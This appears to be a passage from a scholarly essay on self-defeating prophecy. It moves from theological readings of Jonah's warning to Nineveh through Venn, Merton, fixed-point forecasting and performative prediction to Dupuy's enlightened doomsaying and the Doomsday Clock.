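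Molina's theory explains how God could know the warning would work, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction, because God still announced a fall that he knew would not happen. A Molinist therefore also needs an account of what the announcement meant, such as Aquinas's or Calvin's.

### Whether the threat was honest

When a speaker knows that making a threat will cause it to be cancelled, whether he can honestly leave out the "if" depends on what his words mean.

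If "Nineveh shall be overthrown" is a flat prediction, it is true only if the city falls, and a God who knows that it will not fall is saying something he knows to be false. He does so for a good purpose, but a father who keeps his child away from a pond by saying it is full of crocodiles has still lied. Anyone who believes that God has complete foreknowledge has to reject this reading, unless he agrees with Augustine that the city did fall. Whether a human warner may overstate a danger is a separate question, since he does not know the outcome.

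A statement of intention describes the speaker's mind. A woman who says she is going to sell her house speaks honestly if she means to, even if she later keeps it. But nobody can intend to do something he is certain he will not do. This reading therefore suits open theism best, which holds that God did not yet know he would relent. If he did know, he could have had only a conditional intention, to destroy Nineveh unless it changed. Piper describes God's "plan" in Jeremiah 18 in much this way, as a fixed resolve to punish people who are evil and unrepentant. God can honestly report such a resolve without the "unless" only if his hearers can infer the condition.

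A statement of tendency, such as "Nineveh is heading for ruin", describes the world and can be true whether or not the city changes course. A speaker who knows that the city will change course can still say it truthfully. This makes Aquinas's reading the easiest to defend. A true statement may still leave people with a false belief, as it would have done for Calvin's Ninevites, who could only suppose that God had decreed their destruction. The king in the story is less sure, and correctly believes that the danger is real and that God may yet relent.

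God could have told the Ninevites that they would be safe if they reformed, and none of these theologians shows that he had to leave this out. The whole city changed after Jonah threatened it without stating a condition, whereas King Zedekiah refused the condition that Jeremiah stated in full. But two stories are too few to prove that threats work better without conditions.

If God did know the outcome, he had a stronger reason not to reveal it. If Jonah had announced that Nineveh would repent and survive, the Ninevites might have seen no need to repent, which would have made the announcement false.

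## Self-defeating prophecy in social science

A *self-defeating prophecy* is a prediction that fails because people believed it and acted on it, while a *self-fulfilling prophecy* comes true for the same reason. For example, if a pollster announces that a candidate is certain to win, the candidate's supporters may stay at home because they think she does not need their votes, and she may lose. Writers on probability and society have discussed both kinds of prophecy since the nineteenth century. The self-defeating kind raises the same difficulty as Jonah's prophecy, but without the question of God's honesty.

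Calling a prediction self-defeating means claiming that it would have come true if nobody had heard it. An ordinary mistake or a lie would have failed anyway. A self-defeating prophet may be sincere and well informed, unlike the father who invented crocodiles in the pond and knew his warning was false. Supporting the claim requires knowing how events would have gone without the prediction, which is hard even in well-studied cases such as the ozone layer.

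A plain warning differs from a self-defeating prophecy in what the speaker asserts. "The dam will burst unless we repair it" remains true after the repair, but "the dam will burst" becomes false. The wording does not always show the difference, since a speaker may say the second sentence and mean the first, as Calvin thought God had done at Nineveh.

### Venn and the "suicidal" prophecy

John Stuart Mill hoped that a science of human nature might one day predict how people would act as reliably as astronomers predict the positions of the planets. The English logician John Venn rejected the comparison in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, an extract from his book on probability, *The Logic of Chance*. He argued that publishing a prediction about people almost certainly affects them, unless they never see it or cannot understand it, whereas publishing the Nautical Almanac has no effect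 on the planets.

Venn separated this problem from the dispute over fate and free will. He thought it came from foretelling what people will do, not from foreknowing it. An observer may know exactly how his announcement will turn out, and may even tell other people in private, but he cannot publish the result to the people concerned without changing it.

Venn uses Jonah as an example and supposes that he has complete foresight. If the prophet had foretold the city's escape, Venn says, "the repentance might never have taken place". Jonah could have covered both outcomes with a conditional statement, but any unconditional one risked falsifying itself. If Venn is right, even a God who knew the whole future and never lied could not have told the Ninevites unconditionally what would happen to them.

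Elsewhere in the book he calls such predictions "suicidal" and remarks that prophets have been liable to them since Jonah's time. In his example, a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English visitors but benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). An insurance office could insure an English consumptive at either rate without losing money over many customers. But once the English consumptives had seen both rates, they would all apply as consumptives to get the better terms. The English rate assumed a fixed share of consumptives, so it would no longer fit the people who applied as English.

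### Merton, Popper and Buck

The American sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In his example, set in 1932, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent and make it insolvent by withdrawing their money. He applied the idea mainly to racism. White unionists kept black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Many of those workers, with few other jobs open to them, then worked for employers whose staff were on strike, which the unionists could cite as evidence.

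Merton calls the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "reign of error", because the false prophet can cite events as proof that he was right all along. A self-defeating prophet makes a forecast that is sound until he publishes it, and events then make him look wrong. Merton did not think runs on sound banks were inevitable. Once the government insured deposits, depositors who knew their money was safe had no reason to act on a rumour. American bank failures fell from an average of 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929 to 28 a year in the twelve years after insurance began.

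Merton's 1948 essay mentions self-defeating prophecy only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy" and refers the reader to his 1936 article, which credits the phrase to Venn. The example in the 1936 article is Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become concentrated and the masses poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised and bargained collectively, and this slowed the process Marx had described. Venn's example was Jonah, whom the 1948 essay never mentions.

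In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper used "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event predicted, whether it helps to bring about the event or to prevent it. For example, if everyone hears that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, people will sell on the third day and prices will fall that day instead of rising. Popper took the name from the Greek legend in which an oracle warned King Laius that his son would kill him. Laius abandoned the boy, who grew up without knowing his father and killed him in a quarrel. The legend illustrates only predictions that help to bring about the event. Jonah's warning, which helped to prevent the destruction of Nineveh, is an example of the other kind.

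Merton thought these effects were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change the comet's orbit. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1956 that a computer may predict that a missile will miss and send it a correction that makes it hit. Popper also came to doubt that the effect separates the social sciences from the natural ones. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that the effect needs agents with beliefs and goals, but that the agents need not be human.

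Roger Buck's 1963 paper on what he called reflexive predictions contains the example that philosophers usually cite, which Harel quotes. An agricultural economist foresees a surplus of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe him and turn so much land over to other uses that the surplus never appears. Buck sets four conditions for a reflexive prediction:

1. It would have had a different truth-value if its publicity had been different (if, say, the economist had kept it to himself).
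2. People would not have held the beliefs that moved them without the publicity it had.
3. They believed it and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
4. Something about its publicity, or the effects of that publicity, was abnormal or at least unexpected, either to the predictor or to the people discussing the case.

Jonah's prophecy meets the first three conditions if Nineveh would have fallen had he said nothing. The fourth is harder to apply. It seems designed to exclude predictions that everybody understands as warnings, because nobody is surprised when a warning works. Prophets ordinarily announced judgments to the people concerned, and Jonah says he expected God to relent. If the unstated condition in Jonah's message was as easy to understand as Calvin claimed, Buck would have had little reason to call the message reflexive.

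Later philosophers dropped most of Buck's conditions and asked only whether the way a prediction was published helped to make it true or false. Harel shows that this is too loose. A scholar might predict how many articles will appear in a certain kind of journal, then make the prediction wrong by one by publishing it in such a journal, even though nobody believed it or reacted to it. Harel also insists that a prediction is self-defeating only in relation to particular people who react to it. Jonah's prophecy would not have defeated itself if he had shouted it to the sailors at Joppa instead of the people of Nineveh.

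### A forecast that stays true

Venn thought a forecaster could not solve this problem by allowing for the public's reaction, because people would then react to the corrected forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible for this reason (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, in a separate paper, the social scientist Herbert Simon responded by showing that under certain conditions at least one forecast comes true even after everyone has heard and reacted to it.

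Suppose the chance of a disaster depends on the forecast people hear. Let *p* be the chance the forecaster announces and *f*(*p*) the actual chance once people have reacted. The forecast is true if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a *fixed point* of *f*.

In case (a), *f*(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. If people hear that there is no danger, the chance of disaster is 0.6. The more alarming the forecast, the more precautions they take, and the lower the chance falls. A forecaster who announces 0.6 will be wrong, because the chance drops to 0.3. If he announces 0.3 instead, people relax and the chance rises to 0.45. If he announces 0.45, the chance is 0.375. To find a forecast that stays true once announced, he solves *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4.

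Such a forecast must exist whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never produces a sudden jump in the chance. This can be shown on a square with the announced chance along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 1. True forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of *f* starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal, since no chance is below 0, and ends at the right edge on or below it, since no chance is above 1. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. A theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used, extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

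Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem does not require the forecaster to find the fixed point by repeated correction, as in the series 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375. Buck assumed that it did, and *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani 1965) corrected him, pointing out that the theorem holds whether or not such a series settles down. If *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, for instance, an announcement of 0.9 yields 0.1, an announcement of 0.1 yields 0.9, and the corrections alternate forever. But 0.5 is still a true forecast, and a forecaster who knew the formula could announce it at once.

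Simon studied how a published poll may move an election in either direction, since some voters like to join the winning side and others rally to the loser. He showed that a pollster who knew the size of these effects could still publish an accurate figure. A later critic objected that his proof assumes votes vary continuously, when they come in whole numbers. This matters little in a large electorate, because rounding shifts the result by only a vote or so. The assumption fails more seriously when people all respond at once.

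### The case with no true forecast

In case (b), people act only if the forecast is at least 0.5. If they act, the chance of disaster is 0.05, and otherwise it is 0.6.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance, case (a) | Resulting chance, case (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

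In case (b), the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no announcement is true. A forecast of 0.5 or more is too high because it makes people act, and a forecast below 0.5 is too low because people don't act.

Nineveh, as Venn described it, has this structure, with ruin and survival as the two announcements. The Ninevites also responded as a body. If each household had decided for itself, some would have fasted at a mild warning and others only at a dire one, and the city's response might have risen smoothly with the severity of the threat. The royal decree, which bound every person and animal, removed that smoothness. Venn was therefore right about Nineveh, assuming good news would have kept the people from repenting, but wrong to think that a forecaster can never allow for the reaction.

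Merton's bank can be modelled in the same way, with the jump reversed. Suppose depositors withdraw their money only if they hear that the chance of failure is at least 0.5, and that the chance is 0.9 if they withdraw and 0.02 if they don't. Forecasts of 0.02 and 0.9 would then both be true if announced, and the forecaster helps determine which one comes about. If the reaction is self-defeating, meaning that more alarming forecasts always lower the risk or leave it unchanged, at most one forecast can be true, and in case (b) none can.

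### What the theorem takes for granted

A forecaster needs to know *f* to use the theorem. If he believes that the reaction follows case (a) but people are more easily frightened than that, so that the chance is 0.6 − 0.7*p*, his announcement of 0.4 will produce a chance of 0.32. He can learn from such errors if he makes the same kind of forecast every month. Someone who warns once of a single disaster has no earlier forecasts to learn from and would have to guess how people will react.

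The theorem also assumes that people believe the forecast and that their reaction is continuous. But reactions often jump at a threshold, because many decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to evacuate a town. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed line. Continuous behaviour by individuals does not guarantee a correct forecast either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

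A rival forecaster also changes the true forecast. If a second prophet in case (a) announces that there is no danger, and people act on the average of the two figures, the first prophet's true forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.48, because his rival's reassurance weakens the precautions. In case (b), if one prophet announces 0.6 and the other 0, the average is 0.3, nobody acts, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The first prophet's warning is then true because the second persuaded people not to heed it. Jeremiah was in something like this position when Hananiah promised that Babylon's yoke would be broken within two years.

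A forecaster can avoid the problem without a theorem by publishing both conditional forecasts, as Venn suggested, with a probability of 0.6 if people do nothing and 0.05 if they act. That statement stays true whatever they do. People may still not act on it, as Zedekiah did not when Jeremiah told him both outcomes.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists returned to the subject when they began to train models on data that earlier models had affected. For example, a bank sets interest rates based on its predictions of who will default, and the rates influence who defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is about. (Chisholm uses the word differently, for an announcement by which God commits himself to act.) They define a model as *performatively stable* if it is the best model for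 the data that arise after people have acted on its predictions. The fixed point here is a whole model instead of a single number.

Engineers usually deal with shifting data by deploying a model, collecting the new data, retraining the model and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this procedure settles at a stable model. Roughly, it does so if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. In case (a), for example, each correction is half the size of the one before, so the series converges to 0.4. With *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* the corrections never shrink, and retraining alternates between two values.

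A stable model can still be a bad one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case whose only stable model does not account for how strongly predictions affect outcomes. That model's errors can be arbitrarily larger than those of the best available model, which does better partly by steering people toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

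Steering becomes a problem when more than one forecast would come true if announced. A forecaster paid for accuracy would choose whichever fixed point gave him the best score. In the bank example, forecasting safety would earn the better average score, but only because of the numbers chosen. If a run were certain to ruin the bank, forecasting failure would score better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, look for arrangements that reward honest forecasts without giving the forecaster a reason to prefer one fixed point to another. One such arrangement is a prediction market, where people bet on an event and the price serves as the forecast. If every trader is small, none can gain by trying to move the outcome, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

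Most of this work assumed, like the theorems of 1954, that people's reactions have no sudden jumps. In 2025 Perdomo removed the assumption for predictions that affect only the outcome and not the characteristics used to predict it. He proved that a forecaster who may choose at random among several forecasts can always find accurate predictions, however people react. "Accurate" here means that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, both overall and within any of a chosen set of groups. The proof comes with a practical method, and quadrupling the number of observations halves the remaining error. In February 2026, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proved that a large family of learning methods arrives at stable models. The family consists of methods that do about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice would have done in hindsight.

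These results answer Morgenstern for repeated forecasts, but they help little with a single warning like Jonah's. Perdomo also shows that accuracy may be of little use. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below if it is higher, so no single forecast matches the chance that results from it. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% will be right on average, but the event then happens about half the time and his forecasts give no clue to when. If he always forecast 0%, he would be slightly wrong, and the event would happen only one time in a hundred.

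*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review from January 2026, distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence what happens, and notes that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. A risk score that leads to good treatment will look too pessimistic afterwards. Retraining it on the treated patients may then make it underestimate how much danger such patients are in without treatment.

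The conflict is sharpest in case (b), if the same threat recurs. The forecaster could announce exactly 50% on two occasions out of eleven and slightly under 50% on the other nine. People would act on the two occasions, when the chance of disaster would be 5%, but not on the other nine, when it would be 60%. Disaster would then strike half the time, so his forecasts would be right on average, although each one would be wrong on its own. If he always announced 60% instead, every forecast would be wrong, but disaster would strike only one time in twenty for as long as people believed him. Dupuy, who also uses fixed points, starts from this conflict between a true forecast and a useful one.

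## The Jonah paradox: Anders, Jonas and Dupuy on foretelling disaster to prevent it

The Ninevites believed Jonah at once, but most people who warn of disasters are not believed so readily. The German Jewish philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) wrote a parable about a prophet whom nobody believes. Dupuy quotes it at length in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, taking it from Anders's 1972 book on the nuclear age.

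### Noah mourns tomorrow's dead

In Anders's retelling, Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a beloved child or his wife may wear, and goes into the city. A small crowd asks who has died. Noah answers that many have, and that his listeners are the dead. This amuses them. When they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow." The day after tomorrow, he tells them, the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. Then he goes home and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark so that the prophecy "may become false". A roofer joins them, because it is raining over the mountains.

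Noah behaves like a man who has already lost his neighbours, and this lets a few of them imagine that loss too, though he gives the city no new information. Anders thought modern people badly needed such help. *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?* (Grelz, 2025) explains Anders's idea of a "Promethean differential", the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. They could build the hydrogen bomb but could not picture what it would do, and Anders called them blind to the apocalypse. He thought they had a duty to face their fear and stretch their imagination until it matched their power.

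The carpenter's offer is less paradoxical than it sounds. The rain has already begun, and an ark cannot stop a flood. By helping to build one, the carpenter hopes to prove false Noah's claim that he, the carpenter, is dead, so the parable is about surviving a disaster. Dupuy reads it as a story about preventing one, which suits his subject better because an ark would not protect anyone from nuclear war.

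### Jonas and the worse forecast

Anders had been friends with the philosopher Hans Jonas since their student days in the 1920s. According to Grelz, Jonas wrote to Anders before publishing a book of essays in 1974 to apologise for coming so close to Anders's arguments. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father.

Jonas developed those arguments in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He asks people to act so that genuine human life can continue on earth, which requires knowing the distant effects of their technology. Because forecasts of those effects are uncertain and often conflict, he advises giving the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss, since nobody can correct a mistake that ends human history. He argues that people may gamble with their own money but not with humanity's existence in the hope of improving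 life, because they can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas also recommends a "heuristics of fear," in which people imagine a loss to find out what they value.

His advice is about how to act when forecasts conflict, and people can follow it without believing the worse forecast. It is harder to apply when either choice could lead to catastrophe. For example, someone who fears nuclear accidents may want to close nuclear power stations, while someone who fears climate change may want to keep them open.

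Jonas also defends the people who give warnings. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he writes, and he thinks it would be the height of injustice to mock alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. He adds, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The "may" is necessary because some alarmists predict disasters that would not have happened even without a warning.

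### The traffic forecaster and the prophet

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who has taught at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, named his paradox after both Jonas and the prophet Jonah. In a passage from *The Mark of the Sacred*, quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* (2015), he says that a prophet of doom must foretell a catastrophe "as though it belonged to an ineluctable future". Yet the prophet foretells it in order to prevent it.

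Many warnings can prevent what they warn of without proving false. Dupuy's 2020 article *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* gives the example of Bison futé, the French road-traffic service. Its forecasters announce the jams that would form if drivers kept to their plans, in the hope that drivers will change them. If the roads then stay clear, the forecasters were not wrong, because they were describing what would have happened otherwise. A prophet, in Dupuy's sense, claims to announce the one future that will happen, so he is wrong if his hearers prevent the disaster he announced.

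Dupuy thinks prophets of doom cannot solve this problem by talking like traffic forecasters, because a merely possible disaster does not move people. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that we have the knowledge but "do not believe what we know". He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. He also cites Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz. Levi quoted an old German saying that things which are morally impossible cannot exist to explain why many Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the station platform at Auschwitz.

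Dupuy therefore has little faith in the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against grave damage. He thinks uncertainty is not what keeps people from acting. When he wrote, forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, and he attributed half of that range to uncertainty about what people would do to cut emissions.

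Dupuy blames the usual picture of time, which he calls "occurring time". It shows the future as a tree with many branches, and a disaster is only one of them, so people assume they will end up on another. If they prevent the disaster, it comes to seem that it was never possible, and the effort looks wasted.

Dupuy's examples show that people often disbelieve in disasters, but they don't show that the way people think about time is the reason. People who insure their houses think of a fire as one possibility among many, and they still pay for the insurance. They may neglect a shared danger for more ordinary reasons, such as the burden of acting and the hope that somebody else will take it on.

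Presenting the disaster as certain has the opposite drawback. Dupuy quotes the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote in 1949 that anyone certain of war helps to cause it through that certainty, while anyone certain of peace grows careless and drifts into war. Jaspers thought that only a person who sees the danger and never forgets it can act sensibly to prevent it. The king of Nineveh was such a person, since he took the threat to be real but also asked, "Who knows?"

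### Projected time

To keep a whole society in the king's state of mind, Dupuy proposes replacing the branching tree with a loop, which he calls "projected time". In projected time, people treat the announced future as fixed, like the past, and their reactions to it bring it about. The prophet therefore has to look for a fixed point, a prediction that still comes true after people have reacted to it.

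Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé, which was a deliberate self-fulfilling prophecy. The planners consulted widely and drew up a picture of the future that was attractive enough for people to want and credible enough that they would act in ways that would make it come true.

Dupuy then tries the same method with a disaster. The picture of the future must be repulsive and credible enough to make people block it. But if they block it, it was never the future, so the forecast does not bring about what it describes. This is why he says the prophet of doom has to solve a self-defeating problem by self-fulfilling means.

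Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". In the fixed future people do avoid the disaster, but there is a very small chance, ε (epsilon), that they fail. That remaining danger keeps them careful, so the deterrent works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the deterrent would stop working. Dupuy illustrates this with Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", in which three seers foretell crimes so that the police can arrest the culprits in advance. When the seers disagree, the dissenting opinion accompanies the majority's. Dupuy thinks a warner should likewise announce that people will avoid the disaster and attach the disaster as a dissenting opinion.

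An ordinary forecaster could reach much the same result without a new theory of time. If people who hear that the risk is small take just enough care to keep it at the stated level, the figure is a fixed point, meaning that it stays accurate after it is announced. Dupuy rejects this translation of his idea because projected time contains no alternative paths. In 2020 he wrote that no probability could be attached to this kind of indeterminacy, although in 2005 he had assigned it a probability, ε.

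The size of ε is a greater difficulty in practice. Dupuy wants it to be almost infinitesimal for a nuclear war. But he began by observing that people disregard disasters they know to be likely, and he does not explain why they would take seriously a disaster with an almost infinitesimal ε.

### Jonah's flight and the near misses of the Cold War

Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away because he foresaw the paradox (summarised in Shores 2022, *Diabolical Diagramming*). His reading is close to that of Pirqe de-Rabbi Eliezer, which says Jonah feared for his reputation, and it faces the objection Abarbanel raised to that explanation. Jonah's predicament is real even if it was not why he fled.

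Jonah fits Dupuy's general account of prophets less well. Dupuy describes a ruse in which the biblical prophet claims to read a fixed future in God's word, but has already allowed for his audience's reaction and chosen a future that the announcement will help to produce. Jonah's announcement instead prevented the future it foretold. Dupuy also wrote in 2002 that modern prophets of doom, unlike biblical ones, predict disaster so that it will not happen. But God sent Jeremiah to threaten Jerusalem in the hope that the people would listen and he could relent.

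Dupuy writes that he developed projected time by thinking about nuclear war (Stanford University Press, *Introduction for The War That Must Not Occur*). A government's threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack is hard to believe, because retaliation would save nobody once the attack has happened. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) argues that the logic of deterrence can be partly rescued only by "existential deterrence", the view that nuclear weapons deter because they exist and might be used, whatever anyone threatens.

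Dupuy says the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times during the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that deterrence had not worked and that "we lucked out". Dupuy thinks this conclusion may be too hasty, because the repeated close calls may have protected people by keeping them from growing used to the danger. He sees the fixed point of the Cold War as an apocalypse that nearly took place but did not.

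He explains what he means by a near miss with a story about his daughter, who flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the plane on the same service disappeared at sea. He was still shaken years later, and he doubts he would have felt the same if she had flown a month or a year earlier.

Shores reports a criticism by Benoît Pelopidas that people seem to need to live through a terrible catastrophe before they are wary enough to prevent one, which is exactly what they want to avoid. Near misses also help here, because they could teach people the same fear without the deaths, but only if people hear about them. Governments kept some of the Cold War's false alarms secret for years. Those incidents may have frightened a few officers and officials, but they cannot have kept the public alert. McNamara's explanation does not depend on the public having known about them.

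### Whether projected time is coherent

Shores explains the theory in stages, beginning with a simplified version in which the catastrophe is certain but its date is unknown, and people can delay it by acting well. The prophecy stays true, and people still have a reason to act. Ahab's family was in a similar position after God postponed its ruin. Dupuy finds this version inconsistent, since the disaster would be both fated and avoided. He also thinks people might give up if they believed it was bound to come eventually.

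He therefore fixes a moment after the catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. At the present moment, *t*₁, the warner says that by this later moment, *t*₃, the catastrophe will necessarily have happened, at an unspecified time in between. Noah uses this tense when he says that the flood will be something that has been. If *t*₃ arrives and nothing has happened, the statement is false from then on. But Dupuy holds that it was true at *t*₁, because the truth of a statement about what is possible or necessary depends on when it is made.

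He also distinguishes causation from a looser kind of dependence. Shores, writing in Ankara, gives the example that if he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, because nobody can travel that fast. So a different present would require a different past, although the present does not cause the past. In projected time, the past depends on the present in this looser sense, while the future does not, since it is fixed. People's actions still cause the future.

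Shores asks what happens when *t*₃ passes without a disaster. If people then fix a new moment, they will build up a record of predicted paths that did not happen, which closely resembles the branching tree. If *t*₃ has no date, the simplified version would have worked as well. He also asks how the present can cause the future if a different present would lead to the same future. This question damages the theory most, because the theory was meant to motivate people, and those who think the future will be the same whatever they do have no reason to act.

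Dupuy defends his theory by arguing that a theory of time must be consistent and "not true, but useful". He compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that scientists choose a geometry because it is convenient. But a physicist can calculate with a geometry without believing in it, whereas Dupuy's loop is useful only if people take the disaster seriously. People act on disasters they know are imaginary, as in fire drills, but such disasters seldom frighten them.

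Aquinas reads Jonah's message as a true statement of where Nineveh was heading, which achieves part of what Dupuy wants with fewer drawbacks. Dupuy would answer that such a statement belongs to occurring time, as traffic forecasts do, and leaves people unmoved. But the claim that it leaves people unmoved is psychological, and he supports it with anecdotes, not experiments.

### People who profit from the danger

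Even if projected time is coherent, Dupuy needs many people to adopt the same picture of the future so that they can coordinate. Shores doubts that they will. People who profit from fossil fuels have strong reasons to refuse, and some may hope to escape the consequences. He retells the writer Douglas Rushkoff's story about five wealthy men, one of whom was building an underground bunker. The men spent an hour discussing with Rushkoff how to control their guards after society collapsed. Shores thinks that ordinary people who see this resistance may lose heart, which would defeat the purpose of the theory.

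Shores takes his alternative from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who compared events to a sea battle whose outcome is still open, with each side pulling towards a different future. Shores argues that an open future gives the weaker side hope, and he recommends disrupting the position of the stronger one.

Shores is right that agreement would be hard to reach on climate change. Nineveh agreed easily only because its king could order a fast. But the men with bunkers are also good evidence for Dupuy, since they accept that a disaster is coming and expect to be on a branch of the future where they survive it. Shores's proposal, like Dupuy's, rests on an untested guess about what motivates people. Dupuy has admitted that enlightened doomsaying, his name for this kind of warning, is "not a blueprint for political action".

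### The quarrel over collapse

In 2015 Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens published a French book on how everything could collapse, and its readers made "collapsology" a movement. In 2019 the French politician Yves Cochet went further, writing that globalised society was certain to collapse within a few years of 2030 and that people could change the course of the collapse only marginally.

Many collapse theorists quote Jonas and admire Dupuy, but Dupuy attacks them in a 2020 article. He calls their cause just and accepts that industrial civilisation may collapse, but he complains that they announce a fixed future and stop there, spreading panic without using their power to prevent what they predict. He also accuses them of confusing certainty, which describes what people know, with necessity, which he treats as a property of events. In his usage, an event becomes necessary only by happening.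 They credit him with the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain, but he calls that idea absurd.

Other French critics, writing in the magazine Sesame (2021), argued more simply that people change their plans when they hear that there is no alternative to collapse, so telling that story is a political choice.

In *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, Declerck and Macraigne (2025) argue that the dispute is largely unfounded and rests on a misunderstanding on both sides. They examine what each side takes a collapse to be, then outline an alternative based on the work of Gaston Berger, a French pioneer of futures studies who distinguished events from situations.

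Dupuy is partly to blame for the misunderstanding. The subtitle of his 2002 book on enlightened doomsaying translates as "when the impossible is certain", and in the book he wrote that the catastrophe must be made inescapable. Sympathetic readers have also taken him to mean that disaster is certain. His distinction between a necessary disaster and a certain one is sound, but the public is unlikely to notice it.

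### The Doomsday Clock

One of those sympathetic readers, Defilippi (2021), argues in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* that the Doomsday Clock is a successful example of enlightened doomsaying in practice. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for its cover in 1947. Midnight stands for the end of civilisation. The magazine's experts moved the hands to two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet thermonuclear tests, and back to seventeen minutes in 1991, when the superpowers agreed to cut their arsenals.

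On 27 January 2026 the experts set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. They explain in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that the major powers had not heeded the previous year's warning and had become more aggressive and nationalistic. The dangers they name include nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence. The Clock still stood at 85 seconds in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* issue, and the next announcement is expected in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

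Defilippi finds Dupuy's main ideas in the Doomsday Clock. Its makers try to get people to believe what they already know, and they use fear to serve reason. Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-founder of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Clock, spoke of wanting to "frighten men into rationality". The makers also ask people to look at the present from the point of view of the end, while the movable hands show that the end can be put off.

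But the Clock's makers do not claim to announce the actual future. In an FAQ reposted by the peace network TRANSCEND, they write that the Clock "is not a forecasting tool" and compare themselves to a doctor making a diagnosis, the same comparison Aquinas used for Jonah. The 2026 statement also lists steps that would reduce the danger, such as new talks between the United States and Russia on limiting their arsenals. The Clock is therefore a conditional warning, like the one Jeremiah gave Zedekiah, and Dupuy's theory is not needed to explain it.

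It is also unclear whether the Clock works. Defilippi counts its fame and its many imitators as success, but admits that somebody still needs to study its cultural effect. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* points out that Langsdorf chose the original seven minutes because "it looked good to my eye". The article, written when the hands stood at three minutes to midnight, also asked whether the scientists would have to count in seconds if things got worse, which they have done since 2020. After almost eighty years, the public may have stopped listening, as Noah's neighbours had. But in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, the Clock's makers say that some people write to complain that they are scaring children, and others to thank them for acknowledging that things are going badly.

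### Whether a warner may overstate

Dupuy, Jonas and Anders all want warnings to frighten people, but none of them settles how far a warner may go beyond the evidence to do so.

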